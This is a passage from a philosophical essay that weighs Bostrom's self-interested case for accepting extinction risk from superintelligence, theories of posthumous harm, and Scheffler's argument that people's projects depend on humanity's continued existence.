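For example, suppose a year of life at the woman's present income is worth 1, and each doubling of her income adds 0.1. Ten doublings, which make her about a thousand times richer, raise the value of a year to 2, so her payoff ratio is 2 and her break-even risk is 50%. If each doubling instead adds half as much as the one before (0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on), a year can never be worth more than 1.2, and her break-even risk stays below 17% however rich she becomes.

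If the same AI also doubled the length of her remaining life, the payoff ratio in the second case would rise to 2.4 and the break-even risk to 58%. Jones similarly found that his planner could tolerate a much higher total risk when AI reduced mortality as well as raising incomes.

Much of the disagreement between the cautious economists and Bostrom is about what success would bring. A person who is already comfortable would gain little from a thousand times more money, but she could use another lifetime. Jones and Robert Hall had earlier applied the same idea to health spending. As people get richer, further purchases add less to their lives while extra years keep their value, so they spend a growing share of their income on staying alive. Jones later argued that this can make it best to slow growth for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner used a 2020 model to argue instead that faster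 growth could shorten the period when we are rich enough to build dangerous technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection.

The selfish gambler therefore needs to know how likely superintelligence is to lengthen her own life, which even a safe and profitable one might not do. If a successful launch gave her only a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 years, and she otherwise lived out her normal 40, her expected years after success would fall to 176. Her payoff ratio would be 4.4 and her break-even risk 77%. That is still high, but a general claim that AI will benefit humanity doesn't establish even a one-in-ten chance, since the treatments might arrive too late for her or cost more than she can pay.

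### Objections to the gamble

Bostrom leaves out future generations, as well as more exotic matters such as the possibility that we live in a simulation. He also notes that nobody can simply choose the date of superintelligence, and that attempts to delay it could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes. He says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. The 97% is the risk below which launching raises life expectancy in the simplest model, not the risk he thinks humanity should accept.

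Critics doubt that these warnings are enough. Haggstrom's views on AI owe a great deal to Bostrom's earlier work, but in *Full speed ahead!* he says he is upset by the recklessness of the recommendations. He calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion as a mere calculation while policymakers treat it as advice. Bostrom justifies the restriction by saying that the problem is too complicated for one paper, so it helps to consider one perspective at a time. That seems a fair defence of the method, and a single perspective can answer the selfish question. But it is a weaker defence of phrases like the one about harbours and berths, which readers will remember without the assumptions behind them.

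One objection to the numbers is based on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the probability of doom to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people, with the remaining 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, yet if anything it seems better than the first, because about 240 million people would be left to carry on. So, according to this objection, if the second option is unacceptable, the first must be too.

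A defender can reply that killing people by lottery differs morally from letting a risky technology go ahead, and that the lottery leaves some people with vastly more life than others. These replies have some force, but they concern morality. A purely self-interested person who might be anyone has the same 3% chance of survival under both deals, and she may well prefer the one that could end humanity. Everyone she loves would survive that gamble if she did, whereas winning the lottery would probably mean losing nearly all of them, unless the organisers drew families and friends together. The comparison shows how little a selfish calculation has to do with what people think is right, but it doesn't show that the calculation is mistaken about her interests.

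Another objection is that the risk accumulates when the choice is repeated. Suppose someone accepts a 1% chance of extinction each year whenever this brings the benefits of AI a year closer. One such decision looks reasonable compared with a yearly death rate of 2.5%, but over a century the chance of extinction reaches 63%, and those killed would include people who adopted the policy to live longer.

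The usual answer is that superintelligence is a single gamble. Once it has succeeded, nothing comparable is left to gain, and a person who hopes to live for a thousand years would have strong reason to stop taking such risks. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on whether the launch would end the danger or begin a longer period of it. The figure of 1,400 years assumes a death rate of only 0.07% a year after the launch. If a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe continued, life expectancy would be about 93 years. The payoff ratio would fall to 2.3, and the break-even risk of the first gamble would fall to 57%.

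Some critics say that the argument reflects the interests of a sick person over 60 with no family and misrepresents everyone else's. They are largely right about timing, because the student of 20 loses very little by waiting. But they are wrong if the choice is between now and never, since the student then has a break-even risk of over 95% if the prize is 1,400 years. Bostrom acknowledges the conflict over timing and thinks that giving extra weight to people who are badly off favours an earlier launch. Concern for one's grandchildren is a reason to delay, but he expects concern for parents and grandparents roughly to balance it. He also warns that if the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, each new group of them may have its own reasons to wait, and the launch may never happen.

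Some people also hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. If years after 70 added nothing, only a better quality of life could justify the student or the woman of 40 in risking the decades they have left before then. Bostrom suspects that people hold this view because they associate age with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence is supposed to remove. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives even when they are ill, but much weaker evidence about whether someone's nine-hundredth year would be worth as much to her as her fiftieth.

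Haggstrom guesses that if ordinary people were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most would not say 95%, or even 1%, and would think the question absurd. He adds that many people, himself included, care about generations to come. He says that launching the AI anyway, because people's "true" interests lie in longer life, would be a kind of paternalism. Bostrom notes that what people say they want may differ from what is best for them, since they may have different beliefs about the risk, care about other people, or misunderstand their own interests.

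Which of them is right depends partly on the theory of well-being. For a hedonist, the woman's horror at the question is not evidence that a thousand pleasant years would be bad for her. On a desire theory, what she wants counts directly, but her quick reaction to a strange question may not show what she would want if she knew the facts and thought it through.

Finally, Haggstrom objects that the paper does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, whereas whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he thinks the support of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. A defender could reply that people whom superintelligence might have saved from dying of old age haven't consented to stopping it either. Consent affects whether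 anyone may launch superintelligence, but not whether the gamble is good for the woman of 40.

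## Can humanity's end harm someone who is already dead?

Bostrom calculates his break-even risks as if dying in an extinction harms a person only by taking her remaining years. If it also harms her in some other way, and she dies without warning, the further harm must come from something that never affects her experience. Usually that will be something that happens after her death, or something that would have happened but now never will. Philosophers call this posthumous harm.

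Suppose a 65-year-old medical researcher, who would otherwise live to 80, has spent 35 years on a cure for a fatal disease. The cure needs another 20 years of work, so she won't live to see it in any case. If she dies of a stroke tonight, a younger colleague will finish it 20 years later, whereas if everyone dies tonight, no one will. She loses 15 years of life either way, but extinction may harm her more.

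### Three theories and an unfinished cure

Two of the three main kinds of theory of well-being allow that things can benefit or harm people once they are dead, though Heathwood (2026) suggests in *Posthumous Harm* that most people would deny this.

Hedonism does not, since it counts only experience. If the researcher spends her last evening happily convinced that her work will save people, the evening is equally good for her whether or not there will be any people to save. Fred Feldman devised an exception, a form of hedonism in which a pleasure's value depends partly on whether the thing the person is pleased about is true. The pleasure she took for 35 years in the thought of future patients might then be worth less if there were never going to be any.

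On a desire theory, how well someone's life goes depends on whether what she wants comes about. If a researcher wants her work to lead to a cure, and it will do so after her death unless everyone dies, then extinction is worse for her than ordinary death, even though she never learns of the difference.

On an objective list theory, the answer depends on what is on the list. If knowledge is on it, extinction can't take away what she has already discovered about the disease. If false belief is listed as bad, extinction means she dies with one more false belief, that a cure is coming, but it is hard to see how this could make her life much worse. Achievement matters more. Dorothy Grover has suggested that events after a person's death can change the quality of her life by changing the value of what she accomplished, and David Velleman has suggested that later events can change the meaning of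 earlier ones. If achievement or a meaningful life is on the list, 35 years of work may make for a better life if it led to a cure than if it didn't.

A common objection to objective list theories is that nothing can be good for a person if she wouldn't care about it even when she was rational and aware of it. This objection doesn't apply to the researcher, because she cares about the cure. But it does make it difficult to claim that humanity's end is bad for someone who never thought about what would happen after her death.

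### Who suffers the harm, and when?

If the failure of the cure is bad for the researcher, we should be able to say when it is bad for her, but she no longer exists when it fails. McMahan gave up the rule that a person must exist at the time of her misfortune, but many philosophers would rather keep it, and the best-known accounts of posthumous harm are meant to satisfy it.

George Pitcher argued in 1984 that the victim of a posthumous harm is the person who was once alive. The philosopher George Berkeley had a son who died at 14, and Pitcher supposes that an inherited condition made this inevitable. Berkeley would have been miserable if he had known, but Pitcher thinks he was unfortunate even if he didn't, because he loved a boy who was going to die young. Even if Berkeley had died first, it would have been true during his life that his son was going to die young. Similarly, if humanity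 ends tonight, the researcher spent her whole career on a cure that was never going to arrive.

In the 1970s, Joel Feinberg proposed that a person's interests survive her death and are themselves the victims of posthumous harm. He later withdrew this proposal because it treated each interest as if it were a person, and he adopted Pitcher's view instead.

In *Mortal Harm*, Steven Luper (2007) argues that both death and the events after it harm us while we are alive. He rejects the view, which seems natural, that harm comes after its cause, as pain comes after you stub your toe. He argues that a thing can suffer harm at a given time only if its well-being could go up or down at that time. Having no friends is not a misfortune for a shoe, because a shoe's well-being can't change. On any of the three theories of well-being, a dead person's can't either.

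Pitcher denied that posthumous harm involves backward causation, in which an asteroid tonight would change the researcher's life in her thirties. In one of his examples, the world blows up under Ronald Reagan's successor. The explosion would make it true that Reagan was already the second-to-last president while he was in office, but it wouldn't cause anything to happen during his term. Heathwood applies the same reasoning to desires. The researcher's desire was about the future, so whether it is fulfilled depends on the future.

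Hauskeller, in *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (2017), is not persuaded. He argues that if it was already true in Reagan's time that only one more president would follow, then no other outcome was possible. This does not seem to follow, because a statement about what will happen can be true without the event being inevitable. Even if such statements are not yet true or false, one can say, as Heathwood notes, that the desire becomes frustrated only when the time comes. That view may have its own problems, but it does not involve backward causation.

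Another of Hauskeller's objections is more troublesome. Suppose a philosopher's masterpiece is lost after his death, someone finds a copy 200 years later, and a thousand years after that the world has forgotten him again. If posthumous events count, his life goes from good to bad to good and back to bad, and nobody can ever say how well it went. A believer in posthumous harm can answer that there is a fact about how well it went, and we are just slow to learn it. But the example shows that it matters how far ahead a wish extends. If the researcher wants humanity to last forever, her wish will almost certainly fail whatever happens tonight, so extinction tonight almost certainly doesn't change the outcome. It changes the outcome only for wishes that would otherwise have come true, such as her wish for a cure within twenty years.

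Richard Brandt raised a different problem. When his son was six, he wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If he no longer wants to when he turns 50, it seems implausible that he is worse off for not riding, though some philosophers think he is. If a desire that has disappeared doesn't count, then the desires of the dead shouldn't count either, since they have disappeared too.

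In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) answers many such cases by pointing out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it then. Someone who doesn't expect an afterlife can't make her wishes about what happens after her death conditional in this way, but she still has them. Yet the boy might have insisted that he wanted the ride even if he later changed his mind, and it still seems harmless to ignore him. One could add that he did change his mind, whereas the researcher died still wanting the cure. Heathwood is doubtful about this too, because ignoring the boy's wish would seem just as harmless if he had lost it through a bump on the head.

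Another response is that frustrating the boy's old wish does harm him, but the harm is in the past and we can rationally disregard it. People do seem to treat past pain this way. In another of Parfit's cases, a patient who will remember neither operation would rather have had ten hours of agony yesterday than face one hour tomorrow. If the researcher treats all past harms like this, she has less reason to fear extinction. On Pitcher's account, much of the harm would fall on the 35 years she has already spent wanting the cure, so she could accept that it was real and still give it little weight when deciding what risks to take tonight. But Heathwood questions whether this attitude is as reasonable for harms that nobody feels. We are relieved to hear that a pain is over, but few people would be relieved to hear that their life's work had failed last year rather than next year.

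Extinction makes one response to these difficulties look odd, namely the middle position that unfelt events can harm the living but nothing can harm the dead. Suppose the researcher is asleep when the catastrophe begins. On this view, she suffers an unfelt harm if she dies ten minutes after her colleagues and all the patients, because her project has failed during her lifetime, but not if she dies ten minutes before them. It is hard to believe that her interests depend on the order in which sleeping people die, so the failure of the cure must count in both cases or in neither.

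Our intuitions about promises help less here than they might seem to, because if an asteroid wiped out humanity, nobody would be breaking a promise. Nagel thought that breaking a deathbed promise injures the dead man, and many people who doubt that the dead can be harmed still agree that we can wrong them. It also seems rational to care how our projects fare after we die even if posthumous events are harmless, which Luper (2004) denies in *Posthumous harm*. The researcher could care about the cure for the sake of the patients.

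### The stranger on the train

Even if desires about the time after death can count, it doesn't follow that all of them do. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows they will never meet again and the feeling won't last. Suppose she succeeds years later and he never hears of it. If fulfilling any desire is good for the person who has it, her success makes his life go better.

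Parfit rejects this as implausible in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), an appendix to the same book, using a version in which the stranger recovers from an apparently fatal disease. The implications are even stranger in an extinction. Someone who strongly wanted all eight billion people to do well would lose far more by dying with them than a misanthrope, who would lose only his remaining years.

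Parfit therefore describes a narrower view, the Success Theory, which counts only a person's desires about her own life. An exile who wants his children to do well could make this sound like a desire about himself by saying that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well. Parfit compares this to saying that Confucius changed when Parfit cut his cheek shaving, because Confucius then became someone who had lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, though nothing about Confucius himself is different. If an avalanche kills one of the exile's children without his knowledge, this doesn't make his own life worse on the Success Theory. But if his children's lives go badly because of mistakes he made in bringing them up, his life is worse, since he wanted to be a good parent and wasn't one. Parfit sees no reason why it should matter whether the father is in exile or dead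 when this happens, because he is unaware of it either way.

Of Parfit's examples, Venice is the closest to humanity's survival. One of his strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. On the Success Theory, his life goes no worse if a flood destroys the city after his death. But if he had worked for fifty years to save Venice, the flood would mean that his life's work was in vain, and his life would have gone less well than people thought. He calls both this conclusion and its denial defensible, but adds that it is hard to see why anyone would deny the conclusion except on hedonist grounds.

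A mere wish that humanity continue fails the test, however strongly a person feels it. The wish passes if she has made humanity's survival her own work, as someone who tracks asteroids for a living may have done. For most people, who have not, humanity's survival matters on this theory only if something else they are doing, such as finding a cure, needs it to succeed. How much a person loses therefore depends on what she is working on. A chef whose customers have already enjoyed their dinners has less at stake than an archivist who preserves letters for readers not yet born, unless Scheffler is right that far more of what we do depends on there being people after us.

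Heathwood considers an alternative to Parfit's restriction, which is to count only a person's aims, meaning things they have done something to bring about. Someone who wants cremation and tells his family so has made it one of his aims. It isn't obvious how much a person has to do, though. By this standard, someone who once signed a petition for asteroid defence would have humanity's survival among her aims. It seems more sensible to give an aim more weight the more of her life she has put into it.

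Mark Overvold proposed a much stricter limit. He found it hard to see how anything that happens after a person no longer exists could contribute to her self-interest, so he counted only desires for events that could not occur without her. This excludes the researcher's desire for a cure and anyone's desire that humanity continue, since both could be fulfilled without the person who has them. On Overvold's version, the extra loss from extinction is therefore zero, as it is for a hedonist. His argument assumes that posthumous events can't affect a person's interests, so it won't persuade someone who doesn't already believe this.

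### What the cure is worth to her

How much the researcher loses also depends on what she wanted. If she wanted to finish the cure herself, that was never going to happen. If she wanted nobody to die of the disease any more, extinction fulfils that desire, because nobody will be left to catch it. If she only wanted someone to find a cure, a rival laboratory could fulfil that desire even after a fire had destroyed her results. In a variation on the Venice example, Parfit wants the city to survive and also wants to be one of the people who saved it. Similarly, the researcher's desire that is most plausibly about her own life is that her work should help to cure people.

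Suppose the success of this work is worth as much to her as three good years of life. The figure is invented for comparison.

| Theory of well-being | Her loss if she dies alone and a colleague finishes | Her loss if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 15 years | 15 years |
| Desire theory with Overvold's limit | 15 years | 15 years |
| Success Theory | 15 years | 18 years |
| Desire theory with no limit | 15 years | 18 years, plus every other wish that would have come true |
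| Objective list without achievement | 15 years | 15 years |
| Objective list with achievement | 15 years | 18 years |

On the Success Theory, she loses a fifth more by dying with everyone than by dying alone. But the table's figures apply only if her colleague is certain to succeed, and most research fails. Suppose the work has an 80% chance of leading to a cure if she lives and a 60% chance if she dies and others carry on. In an ordinary death, she then loses 15 years plus 20% of three years, or 15.6, because her death lowers the chance of a cure by 20 percentage points. In extinction, she loses 15 years plus 80% of three, or 17.4. The extra loss falls to 1.8 years, about an eighth of the life she had left. In general, the extra loss equals the value to her of the work's success multiplied by the chance that it would have succeeded without her.

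Three years may be too many or too few. One way to estimate the figure is to ask how much of her own life she would give up to guarantee the cure, but she might give up several years for the patients' sake, and those years wouldn't measure her own interest. Aristotle allowed that events after people's deaths might affect them, but thought they did so much less than similar events during their lives. A loss of three years would be less than 5% of the life the student of 20 has left, but for the man of 80, if he had work of this kind under way, it would be more than a third.

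## Do people's projects depend on humanity continuing?

The medical researcher loses more by dying with everyone than by dying alone because her work needs people after her. If few people are like her, most of us would lose little more from extinction than our remaining years, and the selfish case for accepting some risk of it is almost as strong as before. In his lectures, Scheffler argues that a great many people are like her. He thinks much of what we do matters to us only because we assume that human life will continue long after we die. He calls this continuation the collective afterlife, to distinguish it from the personal afterlife of religious belief, which he doesn't expect.

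### Life before the asteroid

In Scheffler's doomsday scenario, an asteroid strikes the Earth thirty days after your death. He admits leaving out details that might affect your reaction, such as whether anyone else knows it is coming.

He predicts that people would feel "profound dismay" and that few would first weigh up the advantages and disadvantages. The end of the Earth would stop torture and genocide as well as love and friendship, and it isn't immediately obvious which would matter more. He explains the dismay by arguing that valuing something nearly always involves wanting it to last. We can look after the things we value while we live, and we hope that others will do so after we die, but we could no longer hope for that if we knew the asteroid was coming.

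He then asks what people would do with the years they had left. He takes valuing something to involve more than believing it is valuable. A woman who values her garden also cares how it is doing, thinks it appropriate to care, and sees reasons to water it. An activity can therefore become less important to a person because she sees less reason to do it, cares less how it goes, or comes to doubt that it is worthwhile.

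Scheffler's main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Success may be a long way off, so the asteroid will probably arrive first. And most of a cure's value would come from preventing suffering over many generations, so even a cure discovered tomorrow would do only a fraction of the good that researchers hope for. He thinks either feature alone would make a project vulnerable, and he finds one or both in much of science and technology, and in political activism, institutional reform and environmental protection.

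Extinction does more damage to such a project the sooner it comes. Our 65-year-old researcher will live to 80, so in her scenario the asteroid hits in 15 years, before a cure that needs 20 more years can be finished. For a 30-year-old colleague who will live to 82, it hits in 52 years, so the same cure would help patients for 32 years. That is much less than forever, but still a strong reason to do the work.

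Scheffler also doubts that people would be as keen to have children if those children would die no later than thirty days after their parents. He expects projects aimed at personal comfort and pleasure to be least affected, though he wonders what people would find comforting or pleasant in such a situation.

### A world without births

Scheffler turns to P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men* to set aside the deaths of loved ones in the impact. In the novel, humans have become infertile, and nobody has given birth for more than 25 years. The species will die out with the people now alive, but they can all still expect a normal lifespan, so nobody's loved ones die early in this infertility scenario. There are also no particular future people to grieve for, since they will never exist. If the prospect would still horrify us, the horror must have some other source.

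James imagines that mass infertility would lead to more suicides, and to lethargy and depression among those who live on. In her novel, the British government opens pornography shops to keep up people's interest in sex, in case the infertility turns out to be temporary. Her main character, an Oxford don, still tries to enjoy books, music, food and wine, but rarely does. Scheffler says that a novelist has no special authority on this beyond having thought seriously about it, but he also finds it plausible that apathy and despair would be widespread in such a world.

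However, the infertility scenario has its own confounding factors. The youngest people would grow old with nobody to nurse them or grow their food, which is a selfish reason for dismay. Scheffler replies that we can add robots to look after them. He finds it incredible that people with good robots would face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. The despair might also come from disappointment, because people had grown up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler doubts that a generation who had always known they were the last would do any better. He thinks they might never acquire confidence in the value of their activities.

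A third distraction, which is harder to remove, is that many people in the infertile world would be grieving for children they had hoped to have. Infertile couples feel this grief now, even though other people are still having children. To find out how much humanity's survival matters in itself, we should therefore consider someone who never wanted a child and whose old age is secure. It is much less clear that such a person would lose interest in wine.

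The two scenarios also differ in which projects they threaten. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, the philosopher Roman Altshuler gives the example of protecting the African rhino from humans. That work would be pointless if an asteroid were about to kill the rhinos anyway. In the infertile world it might become more urgent, since conservationists would need to keep the rhinos safe only until the last people had died.

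### Which activities are vulnerable?

Scheffler thinks humanity's approaching end would threaten four kinds of activity, and he suggests more tentatively that it might also threaten ordinary pleasures.

| Kind of activity | Examples | Why humanity's end would threaten it |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a distant goal | Cancer research, earthquake safety | Nobody will reach the goal, or few people will benefit from it |
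| Creating for an audience | Novels, music, scholarship | Success depends partly on a future audience, even if only an imagined one |
| Sustaining a tradition | Religious study, crafts | Part of the point is to pass on values and practices |
| Serving a group | Work for a nation or community | The group cannot survive or flourish |
| Enjoying ordinary pleasures (perhaps) | Food, sex, reading, nature | Their place in a good life may depend on that life's place in human history |

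Scheffler thinks traditions and groups also matter because people want a personal connection with the future, even though most of it will happen without them. Someone who belongs to a church or a nation that will outlast her can imagine feeling at home among its later members, though she knows she won't be there. The future then seems to her "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. Friends and children who survive her can give her the same feeling, but a group can last much longer.

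Altshuler, in *The Significance of Future Generations* (2020), argues that the prospect of humanity's end can undermine hobbies too, which are far more common than projects like cancer research. A person might start brewing beer only for fun and for the taste. If she sticks with it, she will probably join a club, teach beginners and come to hope that people will still be brewing after she dies. Altshuler concludes that the more deeply she commits herself, the more the thought of humanity's end will spoil the hobby for her. This may be true of some brewers, but a person can want brewing to continue without that being her reason to brew. She may be sorry that it will end and still want to make beer for herself.

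Some of these projects depend on only a small part of humanity. Suppose a man runs a choir to keep a minority language alive. If the language dies out, his project fails even if humanity survives. Altshuler thinks that if another culture completely replaced ours, it would look to us very much like doomsday. People like the choirmaster could lose what they worked for in many ways besides extinction, so humanity's survival wouldn't always preserve their work. Scheffler chose cancer research as his main example partly because it doesn't depend on loyalty to any particular group.

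Other projects might not need human beings. Scheffler imagines a new intelligent species appearing on Earth just as we disappear. The newcomers might enjoy our symphonies, though a human cancer treatment would probably be useless to them. Scheffler thinks their arrival might give us some consolation, but doubts that we would find it as good as our own survival.

The argument about pleasure is the most speculative. We normally count good meals and good books as parts of a good life. Scheffler suggests that our idea of a whole human life may include its place in a long chain of generations. If so, reading *The Catcher in the Rye* might not be as rewarding for people who knew that humanity was about to end. He expects people's attitudes to such pleasures to vary more than their attitudes to cancer research.

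### The conjecture

Scheffler's central claim, the afterlife conjecture, does not require any of this to be true of pleasure. The conjecture is that people in an infertile world would come to doubt that much of what they now do is worthwhile, would no longer see why they should carry on with it, and would care less how it went. These changes correspond to the ways the woman might stop valuing her garden.

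Some things might still matter to people who knew humanity was ending. Scheffler thinks people in terrible pain would want relief just as much as they do now. He expects friendship to keep much of its importance and perhaps to become more important as a source of comfort, although friends usually have interests outside the friendship and might find they had less to talk about. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board was never important outside the game, so the news that humanity is ending can't make it more pointless. That news might still change whether people want to play. If they enjoy games as a rest from things that really matter, they may enjoy them less when little else seems to matter, or they may cling to them as a substitute.

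Scheffler thinks people need only assume that humanity will survive for a healthy and indefinitely long time after their deaths, not that it will last forever. Whether they would be right to lose confidence without that assumption is a separate question, which his conjecture doesn't address.

### Futility and oxygen

Scheffler doesn't find it surprising that the cancer researchers would stop, since nobody keeps working towards a goal after learning that it is out of reach. But he does find it surprising that they ever started, because many of them never expected to see a cure in their own lifetimes. Since the prospect of everyone else's death would stop them when the prospect of their own did not, he infers that in this one respect humanity's survival matters more to us than our own. Other philosophers dispute this conclusion.

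Scheffler also considers the reply that many things are necessary for anything to matter to us. Without oxygen, we would be dead and would value nothing. He also imagines that lacking some mineral in our diet might make us lose confidence in the value of what we do, but we wouldn't conclude that the mineral matters more to us than our own lives. He sees two differences between the mineral and humanity's survival. We care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and we would treat its approaching end as a *reason* why other things mattered less. A patient who recovered from the deficiency would probably see her gloom as a symptom, but Scheffler thinks people facing the end of humanity would see theirs as a response to the facts.

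This is convincing for cancer research, where the reason is obvious, but less so for food and sex. James's narrator calls the general despair a disease and lists a constant headache and a tendency to catch minor infections among its symptoms. A widow who can't eat after her husband's funeral has lost her appetite because of grief. She doesn't usually think his death is a reason why soup is worth less. If people in the infertile world lost their taste for wine in the same way, humanity's end would be a cause of the loss, as the missing mineral would be.

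If people know that extinction is coming, their projects may lose their point, or they may only lose the motivation to pursue them. The difference hardly matters to someone who lives through those years, because her life is worse either way. It matters a great deal for a woman who dies in her sleep on the night of a sudden extinction, because she never loses her motivation. Scheffler's scenarios can add to what she loses beyond an ordinary death only through the part of his argument about reasons, since a project can lose its point without her knowing. That part is strongest for researchers and campaigners and weakest for people who mainly value everyday pleasures such as good meals.

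### What might survive

Scheffler later published the lectures as a book, *Death and the Afterlife*, with replies from several philosophers. One of them, Harry Frankfurt, thinks Scheffler underestimates how much we value things for their own sake, including music and friendship. He says a painter or composer could find it enormously satisfying to produce a marvellous work even if nobody would be alive to admire it more than thirty days after the artist's death. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a set of reading notes on the replies, he extends this to medical research, which people might still do happily even if no future patient would benefit. He adds that losing the future might help us notice what is good in the activities themselves.

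Frankfurt is probably right about the quartet. The medical research is a harder case, because a scientist who enjoys difficult problems could find plenty of them outside medicine. If she would switch to chess on hearing about the asteroid, her research had a purpose beyond the enjoyment of solving problems.

Susan Wolf, who also replied to Scheffler, grants him more. She agrees that our confidence in humanity's future enormously influences how we understand our activities, and that people facing the end would be unhappy. But she thinks their lives could still be meaningful. As the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her, people could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Many artists and scholars hope only to contribute something to their own generation, and they could still do that. Caring for other people would also keep its meaning, since a frightened person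 needs comfort whether or not anyone will be alive in a hundred years. In an infertile world the average age would rise every year, so there would be more and more caring to do.

How bad Wolf's combination of unhappiness and meaning would be depends on the theory of well-being. If the last generation were miserable but spent their lives looking after each other, a hedonist would say that humanity's approaching end had made their lives much worse. Someone whose list of goods gave most weight to meaning and close relationships might say that it had made them only a little worse.

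The infertility scenario can even be evidence against Scheffler. The last generation might value different things from us without valuing less. The Stoics' and Epicureans' ideas of a good life didn't depend on what would happen centuries later. A mathematician may think that working on a problem is a good use of her mind even if nobody will ever solve it, and a man whose main ambition is to help his grandchildren could still achieve it completely. The last survivor would be dreadfully lonely, but that shows only that people need someone to talk to. Scheffler couldn't avoid this objection by returning to the asteroid scenario, because he introduced the infertility scenario to deal with the complications of the asteroid one.

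He could reply that his conjecture allows for all of this. If a cancer researcher in the infertile world retrains as a nurse, she has lost confidence in one activity and found another, as he predicts. But whether she is worse off depends on how good her new life is compared with the old one. The conjecture could be true of millions of people like her even if most of them were not much worse off.

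Another doubt is about how many people have vulnerable projects. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman distinguishes projects that mainly benefit people who don't yet exist from projects that mainly affect people who do. He thinks most people choose their jobs and hobbies mainly to affect people who already exist. To test whether even these projects depend on the future, he imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and the guests won't discuss it with anyone else. While she is working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same people will still enjoy the sculpture in the same way. Scheffler's remarks about tradition suggest that Alice would now value her work less, because the tradition of sculpture will soon end. Timmerman isn't sure that people would react like this, and he thinks it would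 be a mistake if they did.

Alice's case is extreme, but many ordinary jobs resemble hers. A hairdresser's work, for example, has grown out within a few months.

### An audience on the island

Altshuler defends Scheffler against Frankfurt by separating the value of a work from the value of producing it. A philosopher might still think philosophy is valuable in itself, yet see no point in writing more of it. Great paintings and quartets take hard work, and Altshuler suspects that satisfaction alone would not motivate most artists to keep at it.

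Altshuler illustrates this by imagining Frankfurt on a desert island with a quill and a scroll. Frankfurt knows that the sea will swallow the island soon after his death, before anyone can discover it. Altshuler thinks that most of us in this position would not write the reply to Scheffler, even if we found the subject interesting and couldn't think it through properly without writing.

Altshuler also thinks an audience does more than motivate an author. She wants competent readers to recognise that her work is good, and he thinks this recognition is part of what makes the work an achievement. On this view, a brilliant manuscript that no one can read is in some sense unfinished, and philosophers care about peer review for more than the sake of their careers.

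But as Altshuler recognises, Frankfurt would have no readers at all on the island. Writers in the doomsday scenario would have readers for the rest of their lives. The woman of 40 could publish a novel next year and hear from her readers for four decades. The island example may show that she needs an audience, but it doesn't show that she needs one after her death.

Altshuler argues that approval has to continue, because otherwise a writer can't tell whether her book is good or merely fashionable. Following Scheffler, he adds that creative work is partly a contribution to a conversation that others will carry on. He also thinks a future audience can give a writer a limited kind of survival, though this depends on what personal identity is.

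The point about fashion seems to explain fairly little. Most fashions would pass within forty years, and many authors already write without knowing whether anyone will read them in the next century. They might be unable to write if they were certain that nobody would, but the island example doesn't test this, because Frankfurt has no living readers there either. A better test would be to imagine him in a town of ten thousand keen readers who will all die when he does.

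### Who are "we"?

When Scheffler describes how "we" would react, he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes, however many that may be. He borrows this use of "we" from the philosopher David Lewis but is more cautious with it. Lewis made his claims about human values as broad as he could and waited to see which would hold up. Scheffler has in mind people who don't expect a personal afterlife, which leaves out a large part of the world's population. Someone who expects to meet her friends again in heaven may find the end of life on Earth less threatening, though Scheffler points out that if she were a cancer researcher, her work would be just as futile.

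He offers no data either. In a newspaper essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously* (2013), he appeals to his own reaction and those of most people he has discussed the question with. In the lectures, he says that he finds the conjecture plausible, then stipulates that it is true and explores what would follow. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that how people value future generations is an empirical matter and that philosophers who write about it should engage with social science. Frankfurt had also pointed out that the conjecture is an empirical claim.

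In 2020, Altshuler described much of the dispute as a disagreement about how many projects would keep their value if humanity were about to end, and how much of it they would keep. If so, Frankfurt and Scheffler may each be right about different people. Altshuler allows that a few artists have such a strong need to express themselves that they would carry on regardless, but he suspects they are rare. Asking artists could help, although they may be no better than philosophers at predicting what they would do.

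## Would losing confidence in one's projects be justified?

If everyone in the infertile world lost interest in their work, they might all be making a mistake. People with severe depression often think that nothing they do is worthwhile, and we don't usually conclude that they are right. Even if a survey confirmed the afterlife conjecture, we still wouldn't know whether humanity's approaching end would make people's activities less valuable.

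The answer matters most for someone who never learns that extinction is coming, like the woman of 40 who dies in her sleep in a sudden extinction. She never loses confidence in her projects, but some of what she did may still have been worth less than she thought.

### Belief, value and justification

Scheffler distinguishes three claims about how the things that matter to us depend on the collective afterlife. Take an engineer developing ways to make buildings safer in earthquakes.

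The attitudinal dependency thesis is that things matter to us only while we are confident that humanity will continue. If the engineer came to believe that everyone would soon be gone, she would care less about her designs, even if her belief was false.

The evaluative dependency thesis is that things really matter, or are valuable, only if humanity will continue. On this view, if extinction is coming, the engineer's designs are already worth less than she thinks, even if nobody knows it is coming.

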